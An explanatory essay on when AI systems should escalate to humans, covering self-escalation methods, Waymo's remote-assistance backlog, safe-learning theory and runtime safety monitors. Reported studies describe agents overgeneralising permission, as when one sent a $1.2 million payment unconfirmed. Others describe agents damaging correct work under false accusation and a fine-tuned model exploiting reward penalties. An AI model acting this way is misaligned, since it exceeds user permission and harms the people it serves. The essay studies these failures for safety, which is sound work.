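An agent's need for help may become clear only during a task. Shaikh's method, Bayesian self-escalation, is for a small language model that can pass its task to a stronger one partway through. The method estimates the small model's chance of success and updates the estimate using signals such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. Developers first use finished attempts to measure how often each signal accompanies success.

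For example, a 60% chance of success means odds of 3 to 2. If a signal appears twice as often in failing attempts as in successful ones, seeing it halves the odds to 3 to 4, and the chance of success falls to 43%.

The decision is then a problem of optimal stopping, the mathematics of when to stop gathering information and commit. At each step before the last, the lowest expected cost from that point on is the smaller of

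- the cost of handing over now, *c* + (1 − *q*) × *L*
- the cost of one more step, plus the lowest expected cost after it

Waiting can be worthwhile even when the model would otherwise hand over. Suppose the helper is perfect, the penalty is 100 for an error and 5 for a handover, and the small model has a 60% chance of success. One more step adds a penalty of 0.5 and would reveal whether the attempt will work. The model then finishes with no further penalty if it will, and hands over if it won't. The average penalty is 0.5 + 40% × 5 = 2.5, half the penalty for handing over at once.

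Shaikh proves that the best policy has a cut-off for handing over at each step, though the cut-offs can rise or fall during a task. In a simulation of 40-step tasks, the best cut-off stayed between 2% and 8% until the last step, when it jumped to 75%. A simpler rule that ignored the value of waiting handed over 68% of the tasks, mostly at the first step, and 93.4% of final answers were right. The best policy handed over 40% of the tasks, cost less, and got 96.0% of final answers right.

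Waiting carried almost no penalty in that simulation. If an agent's next step might cancel a flight, waiting for more evidence could do harm, and the calculation would have to include that harm.

The method also depends on accurate estimates. Shaikh proves that when the cut-off is set where acting and handing over have the same expected loss, errors in the estimates increase the average loss by at most *L* times the average gap between the estimated and true chances of success. In the example of a system that reports 96% when the truth is 75%, this limit is 21 per case and the actual increase is 20. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks produce the signals of successful ones, overall accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The model also asked for help in 37% of tasks instead of 47%, because the tasks that most needed help looked like successful ones.

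Shaikh got encouraging results in a small test on real models, which paired two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an older open model, on 257 short Python tasks. The small model alone solved 62.3% of the tasks and the large one alone solved 80.9%. When the small model handed over as soon as the estimate fell below a cut-off, the pair solved 74.7% and generated slightly less text in total than the small model did alone. When the small model finished its answer before the decision was made, the pair solved 75.0% but generated 41% more text than the small model alone.

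The help was not free, because text from the large model costs more to generate. The test also used one fixed cut-off, so the changing cut-offs from the theory remain untested on real models. An early handover also rests on weaker evidence, since the estimate's AUROC was 0.51 near the start of an attempt and rose to 0.76 at the end.

### When every car asks at once

All of these methods assume that help is available. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic signals. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation first. Three days later, in the blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and cars waiting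 for replies added to the congestion.

Nobody outside the company can reconstruct the queue exactly. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that seven driverless-vehicle companies, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their cars need remote help. Invented rates can still show the mechanism. Suppose that assistants can answer 12 requests a minute, and that the fleet normally sends 6 a minute but sends 60 when the lights go out.

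| Minutes after the lights go out | Requests sent | Requests answered | Cars waiting | Wait for the next car to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 12 | 48 | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 300 | 60 | 240 | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 600 | 120 | 480 | 40 minutes |

Twice as many assistants would still leave 360 cars waiting after ten minutes. With the original staff, the queue would be 480, and clearing it would take another 80 minutes if requests then dropped back to 6 a minute.

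On a normal day, the requests have unrelated causes, such as a badly parked van or a closed lane, so they arrive spread out and a small team can keep up. A blackout causes hundreds of cars to send requests at the same time. Testing one car at one dark traffic light would not reveal the problem, because the team can answer a single request quickly.

The queue also changes the right decision under Chow's rule. If a handover carries a penalty of 5 and each minute of blocking a junction adds 1, a 40-minute wait raises the penalty to 45. With an error penalty of 100, the confidence cut-off for acting falls from 95% to 55%. A collision may warrant a far higher penalty, and at 10,000 the cut-off hardly moves, from 99.95% to 99.55%. Even so, a car that treats the handover penalty as fixed will hand over too often when the queue is long.

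Waymo reported to the state regulator that its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes during the peak of the outage. In over 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and staff retrieved the rest by hand. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, describes the stops as over 1,500 stalled cars. But a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, that just over 800 cars had entered the area, so some stopped more than once.

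Most of these stops were less serious than a breakdown, but they still did harm. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. The backlog also slowed the city's emergency dispatchers as they tried to report its effects. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

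### The critics and the remedy

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives said that the cars had performed well in the early stages, that the power company's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic, and that Waymo's protocol was to get passengers to their destinations before pausing service.

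The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, offered other explanations, which he labelled as speculation. A poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. Some Waymo cars were blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats every request separately. He also suggested that the cars might have been rejecting the advice they received.

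Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about regional power outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. The whole fleet now receives this information, whereas previously each car had to send its own request for help. This should shorten the queue of requests far more than hiring more staff would, although a mistake in the shared information would affect every car. Waymo also told the hearing that it had set up a system for prioritising problems and given its hotline staff further training. It declined to say how many cars each assistant serves during an emergency or when its capacity would increase.

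Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. That may be plenty on a normal day.

The outage update addresses only one of the events that can stop many cars at once. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Information about dark signals would not have helped those cars. Koopman had already argued, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

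California now requires companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must also report when a car becomes immobilised and whether several did so at once. But the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a car as immobilised only if somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away, so more than 96% of the long stops in the blackout would not count.

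### Limits of the person who takes over

An assistant who does answer can be wrong. One told the Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals, and the car followed the advice, although Waymo says its cars can reject advice. The other companies gave Markey's office similar assurances.

A car could instead treat the reply as evidence and combine it with its own estimate. Suppose the car is 90% sure it is facing a school bus with active signals, and assistants answer this question correctly 95% of the time. In 1,000 such situations, 900 involve an active school bus, and assistants wrongly answer "No" in 45 of them. In the other 100, they correctly answer "No" 95 times. So 45 of the 140 "No" answers, or 32%, are wrong. With a penalty of 100 for an error and 5 for waiting, the car should wait and ask a second assistant. If the second assistant independently answered "No" too, the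 chance of an active school bus would fall to 2.4%, and the car could go. However, two people looking at the same unclear image may make the same mistake, so a second "No" can lower the chance by less than this.

The assistant also has little time to understand the situation. Waymo's assistants receive a specific question about a scene they have not been following, while the car may be holding up traffic. Markey's office focuses on the connection delay, which Waymo puts at 150 milliseconds each way for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. It also objects that half of Waymo's assistants work overseas and do not need a US driving licence. The assistant who made the Austin error was in Michigan, so neither overseas staffing nor the longer delay explains it.

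A long queue pushes assistants to answer faster. In an invented case, they are right 95% of the time when they take 30 seconds per request and 80% of the time when they take 10. Rushing triples the number of answers from 12 to 36 a minute, which is still too few for 60 requests, and quadruples the share of wrong answers. By Shaikh's formula, the cut-off for acting alone should then fall from 90% to 75%, because the help is less reliable.

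People may also rely too much on the system they are supposed to check, like the participants in the permission experiment who approved much of their AI agent's overreach. Suppose a reviewer working alone would get 90% of difficult cases right, while the system's suggestions are right in 60% of them. If the reviewer accepts half of the suggestions without checking, accuracy on these cases drops to 75%. Asking for the reviewer's judgement before showing the suggestion could prevent some of this, but each review would take longer.

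Even a careful helper may do worse on the cases handed to them than their overall record suggests. In Shaikh's programming test, a large model acting as the helper solved 96% of the tasks that a small model had solved but only 56% of those the small model had failed. Using the large model's overall success rate of 81% to decide when to hand over would therefore overestimate how much it can help. People probably show the same pattern to some degree, since an unclear photograph is hard for anyone, though they may do better where they have information the system lacks.

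The problem could get worse over time as people lose skill. When a system takes over the routine cases, people get less practice, and the cases they still receive are unusual or urgent. Smith cites a US government advisory committee that recommended studying how a loss of skill or labour could affect evacuations and other emergencies. This recommendation does not show how quickly drivers or remote assistants lose their skills.

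Continuing to give people some routine cases can preserve their skill. Suppose a hospital's system hands over 100 difficult scans a month, and its doctors would be right on 90% of them with regular practice but only 80% without it. Handing over another 100 routine scans to provide that practice would cost 500, at 5 per scan. It would prevent 10 errors on the difficult scans, saving 1,000 at 100 per error. The practice would be worthwhile as long as it raised the doctors' accuracy by more than 5 percentage points.

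## Learning by asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

A system must estimate how likely it is to be right in order to decide whether to act or hand over. A system that is still learning its task usually learns this by trial and error. Trial and error works for a program learning a video game, because the program can start again after losing, but a surgical robot cannot use it to learn which cuts are fatal, because a patient's death cannot be undone.

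### Regret and recoverable mistakes

Theorists judge a learner by its regret, the total reward a reference policy would have earned minus the total the learner earned. The usual goal is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average per round approaches zero. If regret equals the square root of the number of rounds, the average falls from 0.01 after 10,000 rounds to 0.001 after a million. But total regret rises from 100 to 1,000 over the same period, which means 1,000 crashes if each unit of regret is a crash.

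Such a guarantee is useful only if the learner can recover from its mistakes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe several ways researchers build in this assumption. Some periodically reset the learner to a starting point, and others assume it can get from any situation to any other. A less obvious way is to compare the learner only with the best policy available from its current situation. Under this measure, a robot that has driven off a cliff accumulates no further regret, because nothing it does at the bottom makes any difference.

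Without some such assumption, trial and error can fail completely. In what Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. The learner cannot tell which is which without trying one, and it gets only one try.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that an agent guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in any environment a computer could simulate will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. Incapacitated here means that the agent no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because it cannot rule out that some neglected behaviour has become the best one. If it repeatedly tries something with a 1% risk of destroying it, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100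 tries and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. The theorem assumes that no course of action earns almost the maximum reward for ever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

One approach is to give the learner the more modest goal of matching a mentor instead of the best possible policy. A mentor is a person or a trusted program that can show the learner what to do. The learner then needs to recognise when to ask for help.

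### Accurate answers or "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a strict standard for recognising the limits of competence. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, and an adversary chooses which one is true and then chooses every input. For each input, the learner must either give an answer within a set margin of the truth or output "I don't know". If it outputs "I don't know", it then observes the answer, possibly with some noise. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit. The number of times the learner can output "I don't know" is also limited, so it cannot pass by refusing everything.

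In one example, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cat, there are six hypotheses about who plays which part. If all the remaining hypotheses predict the same outcome, the learner gives that answer. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", sees what happens and deletes the hypotheses that were wrong.

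| In the bar | Remaining hypotheses (instigator, peacemaker) | Output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | All six | "I don't know" | Fight |
| Ann and Cat | (Ann, Cat), (Bob, Cat) | No fight | No fight |
| Ann | (Ann, Cat), (Bob, Cat) | "I don't know" | No fight |
| Bob | (Bob, Cat) | Fight | Fight |

The first fight shows that the peacemaker was absent, so Cat must be the peacemaker. On the second night the learner still cannot identify the instigator, but it can predict that there will be no fight because Cat is there. The third night shows that Ann is not the instigator.

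Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner with six hypotheses says it at most five times. With 20 patrons there are 380 hypotheses, so the learner says it at most 379 times. A learner that memorised the outcome for every group of patrons might need to say it more than a million times.

The standard is much harder to meet when the hypotheses are more varied. Suppose an alarm sounds only when certain switches out of 40 are all on. A learner that may make mistakes can guess "silent" whenever it is unsure and make at most 41 mistakes. A learner held to the stricter standard may need to output "I don't know" about a million times. If 20 switches are off and the alarm stays silent, the learner can rule out only the combinations made up entirely of the other 20 switches, which are about one in a million of all combinations.

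A learner has to ask for help more often when outcomes are noisy. A method described by Li, Littman and Walsh outputs "I don't know" about 1,060 times to estimate the probability that a biased coin lands heads to within 5 percentage points, with a 1% chance of failure. A large neural network can represent so many functions that two of them will nearly always fit the data so far but disagree about the next case. A learner that waited for every function that fits the data to agree would hardly ever answer.

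The guarantee also requires the true explanation to be among the learner's hypotheses. If Ann and Bob both start fights, the learner sees a fight on the third night and concludes that Ann is the only instigator. It then confidently predicts peace when Bob comes in alone. Li, Littman and Walsh left this problem open.

Later researchers have relaxed the standard by allowing some mistakes. Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, studies a setting in which some inputs come from a fixed source and an adversary inserts the others. The learner can abstain on the inserted inputs without penalty, but it is never told which they are. Even here, for some simple classes, any learner without prior knowledge of the source must make an error or abstain unnecessarily roughly √*T* times over *T* rounds. That is around 1,000 times in a million rounds, which may be fine for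 a spam filter but not where any error could be fatal, so safety there depends on limiting the harm each mistake can do.

### The chance of surviving every round

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, take this approach. By catastrophe they mean any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. In each round the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the right action for that input. The payoff *μ* is the chance of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving all *T* rounds is the product

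*μ*₁ × *μ*₂ × … × *μ*ₜ

An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Regret here is therefore the mentor's chance of surviving the whole run minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want this total, not just its average per round, to approach zero as runs get longer. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero. Both are possible in principle because the agent can set its caution according to the length of the run.

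The agent never observes the payoffs, since in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It can learn only from the mentor's demonstrations, so it needs a way to apply them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, which means an action the mentor took for a similar input is nearly as safe as the one the mentor would take now. If the two inputs are a distance *d* apart, the two actions' payoffs differ by at most *L* × *d*, where *L* is a constant.

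They prove that even with this assumption and a perfectly safe mentor, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible inputs, here numbers between 0 and 1, into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and asking in one section gives no information about the others. In most sections the agent never asks, so it has to guess and is wrong about half the time.

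For example, with a million rounds, 1,000 queries, 10,000 sections and *L* = 1, at least 9,000 sections have no query, so the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. Each carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000. This result depends on choosing the number of sections carefully. With a million sections, local generalisation would make each wrong guess so safe that the agent would survive 88% of the time.

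The positive result adds the condition that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that could be learned if mistakes were recoverable. One version requires the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary choosing the inputs can force the best learner to make. The other requires only a finite VC dimension, but it assumes that the adversary cannot concentrate too heavily on particular inputs.

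The agent follows a standard learning method called Hedge, which gives a weight to each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that contradict the mentor. It occasionally asks for help at random, to keep learning. It also asks whenever Hedge selects an action that the mentor has not taken in any earlier query close enough to the current input.

The total risk stays small because Hedge limits the number of mistakes and the distance check limits the danger of each one. If an agent makes 2,000 mistakes in a million rounds, and none carries a risk above one in a million, the total risk is at most 0.2%. In longer runs the agent makes more mistakes but uses a stricter distance check, so the total risk still falls. The method fails in the example with the sections because Hedge can make unlimited mistakes when each section needs its own lesson.

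### From staying safe to doing the job

The first paper was only about avoiding catastrophe. In the 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics, the agent also has to earn reward, its actions affect which situations it meets next, and nobody resets it. Plaut and colleagues define regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point and comparing their total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent is penalised for every round it spends there.

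They prove that the agent's average reward can approach the mentor's while its rate of asking for help approaches zero. The proof has three steps:

1. Take a learner that works when it sees the right answer every round, and adapt it to see only the answers it asks for.
2. Make it ask for help in unfamiliar situations, which turns it into an agent that avoids catastrophe.
3. Show that any agent with this general guarantee also earns nearly as much as the mentor.

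The third step requires no change to the agent. The agent never observes the payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every definition of danger that satisfies local generalisation. One can therefore define danger afterwards as ending up in situations that the mentor would have avoided. The guarantee then implies that the agent stays close to the situations the mentor would reach, and mostly does what the mentor would do there.

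However, the guarantee is very weak when situations have many features. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the limit on queries grows with *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), and the limit on total added danger shrinks with *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Numbers describing a situation | Queries in a million rounds | Rounds until the limit on danger falls to 1% |
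|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 934,000 | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might do much better. The queries have to cover the whole space of situations because the agent starts with no knowledge, so Plaut and colleagues suggest giving it existing data first.

### Acting on the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an earlier approach that uses beliefs about the world instead of the distances Plaut and colleagues use. Their agent considers many models of how the world might work and updates each model's probability as it observes more. At each step, it selects the most probable models until they cover a chosen share of the total probability, such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

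Suppose a delivery robot can take its usual route or try a new one, and it has three models of the world:

| Model | Probability | Reward on the usual route | Reward on the new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 26% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 4% | 0.5 | 0 |

On average the new route earns 0.84 and the usual one 0.57. A robot that is 95% pessimistic considers only A and B, which together cover 96%, and takes the new route because that route's worst result under A and B is 0.8. A robot that is 99% pessimistic also has to consider C, so it stays on the usual route.

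A pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new by itself, so it sometimes defers to a mentor, who chooses the action. It defers when the mentor would do sufficiently better under a randomly drawn model of the world and of the mentor, or when it assigns every policy a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring approaches zero. The agent can also outperform a mentor who chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, because it learns to favour the one with the higher reward.

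The main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, and nobody has to list such events in advance. For any such event, the agent's set of models includes a twin of the true model that is identical until the event happens and gives zero reward from then on. Observations before the event cannot distinguish the two, so the twin's probability stays at a fixed fraction of the true model's. If the true model has a probability of 40% and the twin is a hundredth as likely, an agent that is more than 99.6% pessimistic must take the twin into account. The worst case for causing the event is then zero reward, so the agent chooses another action or defers.

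The same argument applies to good events. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing any unprecedented disaster would also avoid producing an unprecedented cure until the mentor had produced it. The agent's set of models must include the true one, and tracking the models' probabilities is intractable unless the set is very simple. Plaut and colleagues avoid that calculation, but they need a reliable measure of distance.

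### Is the mentor good enough?

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. If a mentor has a 60% chance of getting through a run safely, an agent with almost no regret has about the same chance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

In these theories, the mentor chooses an action, which may be easier than checking someone else's. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor might never cause a complicated disaster, yet fail to recognise one developing from an agent's actions. We therefore cannot infer that people who can do a task safely can also supervise a machine doing it.

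The theory also assumes that the mentor answers at once, however many agents are asking. Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco blackout shows how badly that assumption can fail. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available and suggest that agents might learn caution from bad but survivable experiences, as people do after food poisoning. Their current model does not include this kind of learning.

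### Judging which situations are similar

Local generalisation is plausible for many tasks. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a good distance measure would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent must be able to compute the distance to the nearest earlier query, though it does not need to know how the measure works. Plaut and colleagues compare this ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which no method can provide in general.

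Language-model agents can make serious errors of this kind. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user said it didn't need to keep asking. The agent wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then gave it simulated tasks with much higher stakes, in which it should have asked the user or run a check before acting.

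Without the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1% of runs. With them, the rates were 66–81% for Sonnet and 35–58% for Opus, depending on the type of task. In one example, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. The chores were all about code, but the notes did about as much harm in everyday tasks.

Much of the problem was in the notes, 93% of which were broader than what the user had said. But agents given the original conversation instead still took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of runs. The agents treated a file deletion and a large payment as similar because both involved a request for confirmation. A help-asking agent that measured distance this way would classify the payment as familiar and go ahead without asking.

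### Seeing the danger before acting

An agent can ask for help in time only if it can observe something that distinguishes the dangerous case from safe ones before it acts. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent observes everything relevant about its situation. Pessimism does not protect against a hidden change either, because an action that has become dangerous without any visible sign still looks like one that was safe before.

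Agents often have to look for the relevant fact. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) includes tasks in which a request to cancel something matched more than one record. In one version, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in its final message in 63% of the runs where it went ahead. By then the cancellation had gone through, and the user could no longer choose between the records.

Telling agents to inspect everything first would help in such cases, but inspection can sometimes do harm. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) describes an artificial test in which an agent reads records and can then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever it has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can make the necessary change impossible. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, read such a record in a quarter to three quarters of episodes. For all but GPT-4o-mini,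 a one-sentence reminder in the rules removed a third to a half of these mistakes, and repeating it on every record removed most of them. The models could work out what reading a record would make unchangeable, but did so reliably only when prompted each time. The test is far from ordinary office work, though opening a single-use link has a similar effect.

### Tests on large models

None of these theoretical papers tests its help-asking agent on a large language model. Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested a related agent, Mentee, but only in a simple simulated environment. Mentee lets a mentor explore for it when it expects to learn a lot, and it did better than both its weak mentor and agents that explore by themselves. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to build a large set of representative policies.

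Developers often fine-tune a language model with rewards while penalising it for moving too far from a base model that imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this penalty may offer little protection in new situations. An ideal imitator with limited data cannot rule out things that people would never do, so it gives them some probability, which the fine-tuned model can exploit. The researchers found this kind of exploitation when they fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, and called the result bad but not catastrophic. In theory, an imitator that asks for help when uncertain would avoid the problem, but the exact version is intractable and they had no way to test it.

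A cruder method, already available to developers, is to block irreversible actions until someone confirms them. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. The researchers added a gate that held back destructive commands until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. For GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, this cut unnecessary corrections by about 72%. The gate doesn't rely on the agent to recognise unfamiliar situations, but it can stop only the kinds of action its designers thought to include.

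## Setting the conditions under which a system may operate

Besides requiring an agent to get permission before it runs destructive commands, developers can limit where and when a system runs at all. Makers of driverless cars have developed this approach furthest. Much of their vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard often called J3016. It defines an operational design domain as the conditions under which a driving system is specifically designed to function, which can include the weather, the place, the time of day and features of the road and traffic.

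J3016 also grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 3 system may prompt a person in the car to take over when it is about to leave its domain, but a Level 4 system, such as a driverless taxi, must end the trip safely by itself. A Level 5 system would have an unlimited domain, according to ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, an international standard for writing these specifications.

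A short specification for an imaginary driverless taxi might look like this:

| Attribute | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Mapped roads in one metropolitan region | Everywhere else |
| Road type | City streets, and freeways with limits up to 65 mph | Unpaved roads |
| Weather | Dry, or light to moderate rain | Snow, ice or heavy rain |
| Visibility | At least 150 metres | Less than 150 metres |
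| Time | Day and night | – |

Real specifications are much longer. AVSC, an industry consortium, has published a list of variables and definitions that companies can use to describe their domains to regulators and the public. But even a long list has gaps. A freeway with one lane coned off meets every condition in the table above, and so does one where police are holding back traffic.

### Designed for, tested and competent

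A system can be competent in a narrower range of conditions than its developer designed it for or tested it in. Design documents record the developer's intentions and test reports record the conditions tested, but neither establishes where the system is actually competent.

A test can provide a lot of evidence about freeway driving but little about how a car handles closed lanes. Suppose the imaginary taxi drives a million test miles on freeways, meets 100 closed lanes, and handles them all correctly. A car that wrongly entered 3% of closed lanes would still get through 100 of them without a mistake about 5% of the time, so the test can't confidently rule out a failure rate that high. At that rate, if the full fleet met 2,000 closed lanes a month, it would enter about 60 of them.

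Testing can also miss conditions that are common where the system will run. A draft of the ISO standard deals separately with the operational design domain and the "target operational domain", roughly the conditions the system will actually face. ISO also includes a section on monitoring the domain, since a car may leave it during a trip.

### Hazards without a malfunction

A car can enter a closed lane even when every camera, chip and brake works. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) addresses hazards of this kind. It aims for the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies" in the specification or the performance. The specification is insufficient if, for example, nobody decided what the car should do when police slow the traffic. Software that fails to recognise cones at night is an example of insufficient performance.

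ISO 26262, which is older than ISO 21448, covers malfunctions such as a damaged camera. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the vehicle-development standards body ASAM, contrasts the two standards and notes that ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. According to the report, testing every possible scenario is impossible because a car's sensors and software interact in far more complex ways than, for example, the parts of a steering rod.

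ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, which the freeway example can illustrate:

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: an open lane in daylight | Area 4: an odd cone layout that the car happens to handle |
| Hazardous | Area 2: a closed ramp that the car is known to miss | Area 3: a closure that nobody has yet seen the car enter |

Developers can shrink Area 2 by improving the design or by removing a condition from the domain. They can shrink Area 3 only by finding the scenarios in it, through analysis, simulation and test driving. Each discovery moves a scenario from Area 3 to Area 2, so a good search lengthens the list of known hazards in the short term. A successful fix then moves the scenario to Area 1.

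Testers can estimate how much of Area 3 remains unseen, even though they can't count the scenarios left in it. One method, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the share of observations whose type has appeared exactly once as the chance that the next observation will be of a new type. If testers log 2,000 freeway closures and 40 have a layout that appears only once, the chance that the next closure has a new layout is about 2%. Many new layouts will be harmless, and the figure depends on how finely the testers sort layouts. The estimate also applies only to closures from the same source, so it may be wrong for a new city.

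A developer can never find every unknown case, so they have to decide how much residual risk is acceptable. ISO (2021), a draft of the standard, had a chapter on evaluating the residual risk in Area 3. The published version, ISO (2022), keeps that chapter and also has one on what to observe once the cars are in use and how to resolve the problems that emerge.

### Monitors and trusted backups

A written domain has no effect on a car unless something enforces it. Runtime assurance is one way to enforce it during operation. A complex controller, often a learned one, does the normal driving. A monitor checks a safety condition many times a second, and if the condition is about to fail, a simpler controller takes over. The simpler controller does so little, such as braking in a straight line, that engineers can analyse it thoroughly.

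For example, a car travels at 30 metres per second (67 mph) and the monitor runs every tenth of a second. The backup controller takes half a second to respond, during which the car covers 15 metres, and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

15 + 30² / (2 × 5) = 105 metres

One cycle then goes as follows:

1. The sensors detect a stationary lorry 107 metres ahead.
2. The learned controller proposes holding its speed for the next tenth of a second.
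3. The monitor calculates that this would leave the car 104 metres from the lorry.
4. The backup controller needs 105 metres, so the monitor rejects the proposal.
5. The backup controller takes over at 107 metres and stops the car with 2 metres to spare.

If the lorry had been 110 metres away, the proposal would have left 107 metres and the monitor would have allowed it. The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed, so it checks the state the car would be in after one more cycle. As long as the car starts with enough room, every cycle either leaves enough room or triggers the backup. This holds however badly the learned controller behaves, which makes the method attractive for systems nobody can fully inspect.

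However, the guarantee depends on the sensors. If a closed lane and an open lane produce the same readings, the monitor must either let the car into both or keep it out of both. Where the monitor can't detect a closure, it therefore can't enforce a condition such as "do not enter closed lanes" without also keeping the car out of open lanes.

Giving the monitor its own sensors and software can help. Suppose the driving software enters 10 of every 1,000 closed lanes because it misses the cones. A monitor that relies on the same software to detect cones will stop none of these entries. A separate monitor that independently detects 95% of closures would cut them to 0.5 per 1,000 on average. The benefit would be smaller if cones that are hard for one system to detect are also hard for the other. A second detector also adds false alarms, and braking on a freeway for cones that aren't there is dangerous.

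### Waymo's cars on the freeway

Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into a planned construction zone on a Phoenix freeway. The same thing happened five times on 19 April, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that Waymo submitted to NHTSA. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced measures to help the cars better identify and respond to closures. American Bazaar (2026) reports that this first restriction covered only Phoenix.

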